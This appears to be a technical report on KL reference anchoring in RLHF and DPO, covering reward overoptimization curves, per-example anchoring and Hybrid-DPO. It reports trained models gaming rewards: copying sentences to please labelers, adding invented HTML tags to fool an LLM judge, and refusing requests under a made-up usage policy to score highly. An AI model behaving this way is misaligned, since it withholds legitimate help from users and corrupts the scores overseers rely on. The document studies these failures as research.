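# Adaptive per-example KL anchoring and the loss of safeguards where behavior changes most

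## What a reference anchor is and what it guards against

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text. In later stages, it writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring responses more likely. A program can rate some responses, for example by checking a sum or running code. For most of what people want from a chat assistant, no such program exists, so developers collect human comparisons between responses and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which response people would choose. Using those predictions to train the language model is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

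The reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, which is the quality people actually want. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in ways that don't serve the true goal, or that harm it. Overoptimization is the stage of training when proxy reward still rises but true reward falls. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized model really has become better at earning the score, but the score is an imperfect measure of what people want. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that a model repeats because a quirk in the reward model gives them high scores.

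The usual precaution is to penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference's. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty as of 2026.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave several reasons for the penalty when they tuned a version of GPT-2 to continue stories and summarize articles. It keeps some randomness in the outputs. It also keeps the model in the range where the reward model's scores are valid, since a reward model trained only on the original model's samples may misjudge text unlike them. In the story tasks, labelers judged only style, so the penalty also helped define the goal by keeping the text coherent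 and on topic. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

The summarization runs also show a limit of the penalty, which was on throughout. After training on 60,000 human labels, the model copied whole sentences in 71% of cases on one dataset and 98% on another. Labelers still chose its summaries over human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copying because it was a fast test of accuracy. The original model already copied some of the time, so training only had to make copying more common. A reference anchor penalizes distance from the original model, but the model can still exploit a flaw in the labels if doing so doesn't take it far.

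### The objective and its optimum

Write x for a prompt, y for a response, r(x, y) for the proxy reward, π for the model in training (the policy) and πref for the reference. Training then tries to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ πref ),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL term is the average of log π(y|x) − log πref(y|x) over those same responses, so it grows when the policy often produces text that the reference would rarely produce. The number β is the anchor strength, and a larger β means a stronger anchor.

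For a single prompt this problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one average of r − β·log(π/πref). Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, and what remains, apart from a constant, is the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution. That divergence is zero only when the two are equal, so the optimum is

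π(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, calls this the "reward-tilted reference". Each response starts with its reference probability, and training multiplies that probability by an exponential of the score. A response to which the reference gives zero probability stays at zero, however high its score.

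Consider an invented prompt with two possible responses. Response A is correct and a little hesitant. Response B is fluent, confident and wrong. The reference gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. The true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, but the reward model likes confidence and gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. The formula then gives:

| | Probability of B | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL from reference (nats) |
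|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.86 | 0.14 | 1.58 |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms.) At either setting the proxy reward goes up and the true reward goes down, but the true reward falls only slightly with the strong anchor. This is because the log-odds of B against A equal the reference's log-odds (−log 9, or about −2.2) plus the difference in scores divided by β. With a score difference of 1, B overtakes A once β falls below about 0.46.

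Now suppose that B is the correct answer and A is a popular misconception. Rafailov and colleagues give the example that a model should learn about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. The reference, having learned from human text, may well assert it that often. The reward model is now right to favor B, but the anchor at β = 1 leaves the model asserting the misconception 77% of the time. The reference probabilities and proxy scores are the same as in the previous case. Only the true rewards differ, and these are not observed during training.

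### The anchor inside DPO

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains on preference pairs, each a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person picks one response over another is σ(difference in their rewards), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). They then solve the optimum above for the reward:

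r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y|x)/πref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What is left contains only probabilities under the two models. It is easiest to read in terms of two margins, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, define as follows:

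Δθ = log πθ(chosen|x) − log πθ(rejected|x)

Δref = log πref(chosen|x) − log πref(rejected|x)

The DPO loss on one pair is −log σ( β(Δθ − Δref) ), where Δθ is the margin of the policy πθ and Δref is the reference margin. The anchor works through β and the subtraction of Δref rather than through a separate KL term.

A policy that starts as a copy of the reference has Δθ = Δref on every pair. Training then raises Δθ, with a gradient of magnitude β · σ( −β(Δθ − Δref) ). The σ factor starts at one half and shrinks as the gap between the margins grows. If we treat a factor of about 0.018 as negligible, the gap reaches that point at Δθ − Δref = 4/β, which is 40 nats for β = 0.1 and 8 nats for β = 0.5. A larger β therefore flattens the loss sooner, and the policy moves less.

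That stopping point is relative to the reference. A disagreed pair is one where the reference favors the rejected response, so Δref is negative. If Δref = −10 and β = 0.5, the loss is nearly flat by the time Δθ reaches −2, even though the policy still gives the rejected response more probability than the chosen one.

The literature is inconsistent about what β does. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which sets β separately for each preference pair, associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller values with tighter anchoring, the reverse of the account above. That reading has some basis, because β also multiplies the gradient. Lowering β moves the stopping point further away but also weakens the push toward it. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) works out the consequence at a fixed learning rate. Suppose training effectively stops once the push falls below some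 tolerance τ. Setting β · σ(−β · gap) equal to τ gives a final gap of (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1). This is zero at β = 2τ, largest near β = 4.6τ, and smaller again beyond that. Very weak anchors can thus produce very little movement, because training stops almost as soon as it starts.

How much this matters in an ordinary run depends on the optimizer and the learning rate. *GAW-PO* (2026) swept β from 0.2 down to 0.002 at one learning rate and found that standard DPO scored best on benchmarks near 0.02 and got sharply worse at lower values. The drop looks more like damage from a loose anchor than a failure to train, although the sweep compared benchmark scores, not distances from the reference.

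### Update limits, reference penalties and KL targets

Several devices in reinforcement learning use a KL divergence or something close to it, and it is easy to take one for another.

A trust region limits how far a single update can move a policy. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) chose each new policy to maximize an estimate of improvement while keeping its KL divergence from the previous policy below a threshold. The estimate uses data from the previous policy, so it is reliable only for policies close to that one. In their theory, this limit applies in every situation the policy could meet. That produced too many constraints to solve, so they limited the average divergence instead, and they report that the two kinds of limit performed similarly in their experiments.

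*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) replaced the constraint with clipping. Its algorithm, PPO, takes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and stops rewarding changes that push this ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. PPO therefore already had a per-sample penalty, but that penalty pulls toward the previous policy. Since each update starts from the policy the last one produced, many small updates can together move a model far from where it began.

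A reference penalty grows with the policy's total distance from a fixed starting point. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) say that clipping is meant to keep updates stable, while the reference penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking. They object to using the two together because a policy that must stay near both its starting point and its latest version has less room to change as those two move apart. When they put both distances into one penalty, the win rate over the starting model on a helpfulness task rose from 81% to between 88% and 90%, as judged by another language model.

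In practice, developers may use clipping, a reference penalty, both or neither. Lambert's textbook notes that many runs take only one gradient step per batch, in which case clipping has no effect and the reference penalty is the main restraint on the model. Some recent recipes omit the penalty. Lambert's lecture lists the GLM-5 and Kimi models among those trained without one. It also reports that in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final version left it out. Lambert's explanation is that rewards from a checking program are much less prone to overoptimization than rewards from a learned model. On that view, developers have the most reason to use an anchor when the reward is least reliable.

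The third device adjusts β during training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target distance and let β follow it:

e = clip( (KL − KLtarget)/KLtarget, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

β rises by up to 2% per step when the policy is further from the reference than the target distance, and falls by up to 2% when it is closer. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. The PPO paper had a similar controller that doubled or halved its coefficient, but it measured distance from the previous policy.

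Ziegler and colleagues' controller changes β over time but applies the same β to every prompt at any given moment. It also fixes only the average KL budget, the amount of divergence that training may use. An average of 10 nats could mean that the model diverges by 10 nats on every prompt, or by 5 on nine prompts in ten and by 55 on the tenth.

### When the anchor differs by example

Per-example anchoring lets the anchor's strength or effect differ between prompts, preference pairs or samples. If β depends only on the prompt, the derivation still holds with β(x) in place of β, and each prompt has its own tilted reference. If two pairs share a prompt but have different values of β, they imply different optimal policies for that prompt, and the loss no longer corresponds to a single KL-regularized objective. The loss can still be usable, but the derivation no longer justifies it.

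There are two ways to weaken an anchor in a DPO-style loss. You can lower β on the pair, which moves the stopping point z/β further out, or you can keep β the same and alter Δref, for instance by setting it to zero, which changes the point from which the loss measures progress.

Lowering β on selected pairs also weakens their push early in training, a side effect that a global change may not have. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients by their recent size, so they largely cancel a factor that all pairs share, but they cannot cancel a difference between pairs in the same batch. For example, a pair with β = 0.05 starts with half the push of a pair with β = 0.1. The two pushes are equal once each pair's gap reaches about 18 nats, and beyond that the loosely anchored pair gets the stronger push. The looser anchor therefore gives that pair more freedom only late in training, if training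 runs that long.

The proposed methods differ mainly in the signal that sets the anchor:

- disagreement with the reference, usually read from the sign of Δref
- the model's own confidence in its responses or its ranking of them
- advantage, which is how much better a sampled response scored than the average response to the same prompt
- reward uncertainty, for example how far several reward models disagree about a score
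- token certainty, meaning how concentrated the model's probabilities are at each step of a response

These signals address different problems. Reward uncertainty concerns the proxy, and a method can use it to keep the anchor tight where the score is doubtful. Disagreement with the reference and high advantage are usually used to loosen the anchor. Yuan and colleagues, for example, regard the reference as a useful stabilizer when it agrees with the label and as a "misleading bias" when it does not. As the two-response prompt shows, a low reference probability next to a high score can mean either that the answer is overscored or that the reference needs correcting, and a rule for loosening the anchor has to distinguish the two.

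Loosening the anchor wherever the reference disagrees with the training signal could concentrate reward hacking and drift in those examples, because little else there protects against a wrong score. But if the reference is mostly wrong on those examples, loosening the anchor could let the model learn what the labels were meant to teach while the rest of its behavior stays the same.

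## How true reward rises and falls with distance from the reference

Loosening an anchor lets a model move further from its reference. Whether that does harm depends on how the true reward changes as the model moves. Researchers have measured this repeatedly since 2022, and their published curves are averages over many prompts.

### The original experiments

Measuring true reward normally means paying people to rate new responses at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced those people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score is the true reward by definition in their setup and costs almost nothing to measure. They used the gold model's labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train and validate proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter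 version of GPT-3 against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

They used reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a reference penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL of best-of-n from the reference is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

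With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for √KL and R for the gain in gold score, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

They call the constants α and β, but this report uses a and b because β is the anchor strength. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the reference, because its slope goes to infinity there.

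The constant a controls how fast true reward rises at first, and b controls how soon it turns down. Under reinforcement learning, true reward peaks where the derivative is zero, at ln d = a/b − 1. With a = 1, the peak is at a KL of about 20 nats for b = 0.4 but only 7.4 nats for b = 0.5, so a slightly less reliable proxy can make true reward peak much closer to the reference. In the experiments, larger proxy models had a smaller b and almost the same a. Gao and colleagues think b mostly reflects the reward model's errors on responses unlike its training data.

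A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than a smaller one, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL. The optimization method made a larger difference. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a safe KL budget for one method is a poor guide to a safe budget for the other.

A gold model can also be flawed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Some of their policies earned very high gold scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. The gold score may therefore keep rising while quality falls in ways people would notice.

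### The same hump in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same pattern. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO uses a squared error to aim for a fixed margin, while SLiC's loss drops to zero once the margin is wide enough. They tried seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own on 256 held-out prompts.

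Win rates rose with KL and then fell. Runs with looser anchors usually peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger models, and it started to deteriorate almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as their formula, so these results support a rise and fall but don't establish the curve's exact shape.

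Tightly anchored models still showed the simplest kind of exploitation, relying on response length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted each model's implicit reward, the log-ratio between policy and reference. It predicted the reward better in smaller models and in models with smaller KL budgets. They guess that a model with little room to change relies on simple features.

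They trace the decline to the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the chosen and the rejected response and so doesn't constrain responses outside the pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and two annotators disagree about which of the first two is better. The loss is lowest when the policy gives those two equal probability. Giving each of them half the probability achieves this, but so does giving each almost none and putting the rest on the third response, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted probability onto sequences absent from the preference data.

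This is a problem for any rule that sets the anchor from a single pair. Such a rule uses the two log-probabilities in the pair, but a looser anchor also gives the model more freedom over every other response to that prompt. Good performance on the pairs also does not guarantee a good model. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a model's accuracy at ranking pairs and its win rate.

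### How much movement the data can support

The best KL budget should also depend on how much is known about the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out the relationship for a reward learned from M comparisons. In their model the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response has a probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. They prove that with a KL budget of K, no method can gain more than

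σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

One term in the minimum comes from the KL budget. A budget of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K responses, and the best of that many normal draws lies about σ√(2K) above the average. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data carry no information about the others. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), moving further from the reference can't increase true reward, and can easily reduce it if the proxy is imperfect. The best budget therefore grows like ln(pM), so raising it from 4 nats to 8 takes about 55 times as many comparisons.

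To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold reward each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M did almost as well as the predicted form, at 99.0%, so the results show quickly diminishing returns from extra comparisons more clearly than they support the exact formula.

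These experiments measured the peak's height, but the rule for the budget rests on the theory. They also reweighted or selected among responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently, so its best budget in nats could be much larger.

The theory treats p as the same for every prompt. If p varies, a natural extension is to give smaller budgets to prompts with fewer relevant comparisons. A prompt with a tenth as many comparisons would get about 2.3 nats less. This supports basing per-example budgets on how much evidence there is for the reward, not on disagreement with the reference.

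### Why one β never meant equal movement

It might seem that a single β holds every prompt equally close to the reference. It doesn't, and a short derivation shows why. Take one prompt, suppose training reaches the optimum for it, and let s = 1/β. Define

G(s) = ln Eref[ exp(s·r) ],

where Eref is the average over the reference's responses. This is the logarithm of the normalizing constant Z from the tilted-reference formula, so at the optimum ln(π/πref) = s·r − G(s). The policy's mean score is G′(s), the derivative of G. Averaging the log-ratio over the policy's responses then gives

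KL = s·G′(s) − G(s).

For small s, G(s) is approximately s·mean(r) + s²·Var(r)/2, where both the mean and the variance are over the reference's own responses. Substituting this in, the means cancel and what remains is

KL(x) ≈ Var(r)/(2β²).

At the same β, the policy moves about nine times as far in KL on a prompt whose response scores are three times as spread out. Halving β on one prompt roughly quadruples its KL.

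The approximation holds only for small shifts, as the earlier two-response prompt shows. There, the reference gave a wrong but highly scored answer a probability of 0.1. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the KL more than fivefold, from 0.07 to 0.41 nats, because the high-scoring answer is rare under the reference. Halving it from 0.25 to 0.125 raises the KL only from 1.58 to 2.28 nats, because the policy by then gives that answer nearly all its probability and can shift little further.

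Differentiating the expressions above shows that with a single β, one more nat of KL at the optimum raises proxy reward by about the same amount, β, on every prompt. A uniform β therefore gives the most proxy reward for a fixed average KL, and a rule that varies β by example gives less. Such a rule is worth having only if it shifts KL toward prompts where the proxy predicts true reward better.

Real training often stops short of the optimum, and it changes the model's behavior on all prompts at once through shared weights. So the formula is a guide to how sensitive KL is to β, but it doesn't reliably predict the KL of a particular example.

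### Spending a budget unevenly

The curve from Gao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much true reward is lost when KL varies across prompts. The curve is R(d) = d(a − b·ln d), where d is the square root of the KL, and this example uses a = 1 and b = 0.4. If every prompt moves by 16 nats, then d = 4 and the gain in true reward is 1.78. If 80% of prompts move by 4 nats and the other 20% by 64, the average is still 16 nats, but the gain falls to 1.43. By the small-shift formula, a fourfold difference in β is enough to produce this sixteenfold difference in KL, though the formula is no longer reliable at these distances.

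With this curve, each extra nat is worth less than the one before, up to a KL of about 148 nats, where the whole gain has disappeared. So if every prompt has the same curve, any uneven division below that level yields less true reward than an even one.

The curve may differ between prompts, and the case for loosening some anchors depends on that difference. The table keeps b = 0.4 for the tightly anchored 80% of prompts and varies b for the loosened 20%.

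| b in the loosened fifth | Gain with 16 nats everywhere | Gain with 4 nats on 80% and 64 on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.09 |
| 0.4 | 1.78 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.09 |

With b = 0.2, the proxy is much more reliable on the loosened prompts than on the rest, and an uneven KL allocation yields slightly more true reward than an even one. With b = 0.5, the proxy is only slightly less reliable on the loosened prompts, but the uneven allocation yields much less true reward. The two allocations give equal true reward at b ≈ 0.24. In this example, loosening raises true reward only if the proxy is clearly more reliable on the loosened prompts than on the rest.

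The average can also hide the damage. In the bottom row, the loosened fifth of prompts ends with a gain of −0.32, so the model does worse on them than before training. The overall gain is still 1.09, so a benchmark that averages over all prompts would show an improvement.

All of this assumes that a curve fitted to averages also applies to a subset of prompts. Gao and colleagues note that single questions don't follow the averaged trend cleanly. In their example, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 sampling chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it chose a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. A group of a few thousand disagreed pairs should behave more smoothly than one riddle, but its curve could still differ in shape, not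 just in b.

Collecting new labels can also let a model move further from the reference. Gao and colleagues calculate that training a fresh reward model at each of k equal steps would add b·d·ln k to the final gain, if a and b stay the same and the distances add up. With b = 0.4 and d = 4, one refresh halfway would raise the gain from 1.78 to 2.89. They derived the formula from the fitted curve and did not test it.

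### Was the anchor protecting much anyway?

Loosening the anchor on some examples loses little protection if the anchor was never much of a safeguard, and there is good evidence that it wasn't. In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference, which they compare to stopping training early, but it did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Proxy scores at a given distance were higher with the penalty, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. They add that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Liu and colleagues also left the penalty out of their main runs because they had not seen it improve performance.

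But if a KL penalty is only a form of early stopping, lowering β on selected examples amounts to training longer on them than on the others. Those examples move further along the same curve, and any that pass the peak lose true reward. The penalty can therefore protect an example by limiting how far it moves, even if it doesn't improve the curve.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, raise a more basic doubt, which is that a small KL may not limit exploitation at all. Their argument concerns heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Pick a very high score t, and raise the probability of responses scoring above t to c/t. The mean proxy reward then goes up by at least about c. If q is the reference's probability of such a response, the cost in KL is about

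(c/t) · ln( (c/t)/q ).

With c = 10 and t = 10,000, the policy gives one of these responses in every thousand. If q shrinks like 1/t³, the KL is only 0.02 nats. If it shrinks like e^(−t), the KL is about 10 nats. With heavy tails, the proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while KL goes to zero and the true reward stays the same. This is the most extreme case of the uneven budget, where a huge change in a small fraction of responses hardly moves the average.

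Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they examined, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores looked roughly normally distributed for the larger model on text from a chat model, and for the smaller one on random text. When they searched for high-scoring token sequences, they found only modest scores on text that the chat model would almost never write. A bounded reward, such as a mark from 1 to 5, can't have heavy tails. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, their theory predicts that weakening the KL penalty keeps increasing true reward. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, and that selecting for the proxy's largest errors also brings out features that make responses worse. Heavy tails are a reason not to rely on KL with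 an unfamiliar reward, but they probably didn't cause the measured rise and fall in true reward.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the anchor more directly by training models with it, without it, and with gradient regularization instead. Gradient regularization penalizes the size of the training gradient, which steers the model away from sharp peaks where a small change in its weights causes a large change in reward. They argue that exploits tend to occur at such peaks. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after training small Qwen 2.5 models with two kinds of reward.

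| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty did not help the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by eight points. When a language model judged them, the larger model collapsed to 1.9% without the penalty and reached 55.5% with it. The judge was given the correct answer, but training without the penalty still produced superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags that led the judge to accept wrong answers.

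The KL penalty also helped in a chat task with a learned reward model, where it raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 44.2% to 52.8%, while gradient regularization raised it to 59.2%. Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping for all the methods in that task, so the penalty seems to have helped beyond the effect of early stopping, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found. The mathematics comparison is less fair because they did not tune the KL strength for it. They also report repeated runs only for the 0.5-billion-parameter models, and they warn that gradient regularization could lead a model toward a flat region where the reward is wrong.

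These results suggest that the anchor has some use. They also support Lambert's view that it matters most where the reward is least reliable, so loosening it should do less harm on examples with a reliable check.

The anchor can also do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which an automatic checker accepts some exploits along with correct answers. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference's mix of exploits and correct answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would have reached. In one setting, training was already suppressing the exploits, and raising β to 0.3 undid that suppression and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

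A KL penalty does not distinguish between these cases. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The paper's method suppresses updates where the reward model looks unreliable. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, this method reached a higher peak gold reward than any KL strength in the comparison.

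## Hybrid-DPO: ignoring the reference when it prefers the rejected answer

Yuan and colleagues' Hybrid-DPO (HyPO) loosens the anchor by example with a one-line change to the DPO loss. When the reference favors the rejected response, HyPO sets the reference margin to zero, so the reference no longer affects the loss for that pair. It treats all other pairs as DPO does.

### Premature satisfaction

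DPO measures progress relative to the reference, so when the reference prefers the rejected response, the gradient can shrink while the policy still prefers that response too. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β = 1, Δref = −3 and Δθ = −1. The reference gives the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the chosen one, and the policy has cut this to about 2.7 times. The difference Δθ − Δref is 2, so the gradient weight is σ(−2) = 0.119, compared with 0.5 for a policy that still matches the reference.

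Hybrid-DPO replaces Δref with max(0, Δref):

loss = −log σ( β(Δθ − max(0, Δref)) )

In the example, the reference margin becomes 0 and the weight rises to σ(1) = 0.731, about six times DPO's. The weight doesn't fall to 0.5 until the policy gives the two responses equal probability. Lowering β on a pair would weaken the gradient early in training, but clipping the reference margin strengthens it throughout.

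Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, had already found that DPO rarely corrects the ranking when the reference model prefers the rejected response. On one validation set, two public models trained with DPO gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 42% of pairs.

This is less clearly a fault. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that the KL-regularized optimum has a margin of Δref + Δr/β, where Δr is the difference in reward between the two responses. If the reference favors the rejected response by more than Δr/β, the optimum favors it too. They describe this as the optimal trade-off between reward and KL, not a failure of RLHF. They object instead to DPO, which people often use because the reference needs correcting. Their own remedy adds a constraint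 that keeps DPO's target margin from being negative.

Chen and colleagues estimated Δr from the share of raters who preferred each response, then calculated what percentage of pairs a perfectly trained model would rank correctly. For the same two DPO models, the result was 99% at the median value of β they tried. That estimate is probably too high, because a unanimous vote among a few raters counts as an unlimited difference in reward. Still, the gap between 42% and 99% suggests that most of the wrong rankings remained because training did not reach the optimum.

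### How much further the policy moves

The clip also changes how far the policy can move before the loss flattens. Suppose training brings a disagreed pair to a fixed level of fit z, meaning that β times the margin inside the loss equals z. Then

DPO: Δθ = Δref + z/β, a movement of z/β from the reference

Hybrid-DPO: Δθ = z/β, a movement of z/β + |Δref| from the reference

The extra movement equals the size of the disagreement, whatever the value of β. Hybrid-DPO therefore moves the policy further from the reference when the reference favored the rejected response more strongly.

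How much this loosens the anchor depends on how far DPO would have moved the policy anyway. The table uses a disagreement of 50 nats and the same nearly flat point as before, z = 4.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement under DPO (nats) | 40 | 400 |
| Movement under Hybrid-DPO (nats) | 90 | 450 |
| Weight at the start, DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight at the start, Hybrid-DPO | 0.99 | 0.62 |
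| Weight when the policy reaches even odds, DPO | 0.007 | 0.38 |
| Weight when the policy reaches even odds, Hybrid-DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At β = 0.1, the clip more than doubles the movement. At β = 0.01, it increases it by only an eighth, because the anchor is already very loose. Premature satisfaction is also a much smaller problem at β = 0.01, since DPO still has three-quarters of its initial push when the policy reaches even odds. To reproduce the weights in Yuan and colleagues' example at β = 0.01, the reference would have to favor the rejected response by 300 nats.

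These changes are in the margin on one pair, not in KL. Like DPO's loss, the clipped loss does not constrain any other responses to the prompt.

For their main results, Yuan and colleagues also subtract a fixed margin h = 10 inside the loss on every pair, which moves every stopping point 10 nats further from the reference. At β = 0.1, an agreed pair then stops at 50 nats instead of 40, and the disagreed pair in the table stops at 100. At β = 0.01, they stop at 410 and 460 nats, so h makes little difference. Yuan and colleagues tried both values of β and selected settings by validation loss, but they don't list the value they chose for each model, so the size of the loosening in their main results is uncertain.

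When the reference prefers the rejected response, Hybrid-DPO continues to ignore the reference even after the policy ranks the two responses correctly. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) proposes keeping the full DPO loss on every pair and adding a penalty on the reference's greedy response, which is the one it produces by always taking the most likely next token. The penalty applies only while the policy still ranks the rejected response above the chosen one.

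### SimPO and the case for keeping part of the anchor

A more radical option is to remove the reference from every pair. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced DPO's relative margin with the policy's average log-probability per token:

loss = −log σ( (β/|chosen|)·log πθ(chosen|x) − (β/|rejected|)·log πθ(rejected|x) − m )

Here |chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths in tokens, and m is a target margin. Meng and colleagues argue that this formula matches how people use the model, because a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference model. In their DPO runs, the average log-probability favored the rejected response in almost half of the training pairs where the implicit reward favored the chosen one.

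SimPO has no explicit anchor, but its KL from the starting model stayed fairly small on held-out chosen responses. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models. In their later tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 26.0% to 44.6%, while its accuracy on math problems fell from 78.5% to 77.0%. At twice that learning rate, the win rate reached 53.7%, but math accuracy fell to 57.4% and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 61.7% to 54.9%. Gemma-2-9B showed almost no such losses at any learning rate they tried. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they acknowledge that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking because it has no explicit tie to a reference.

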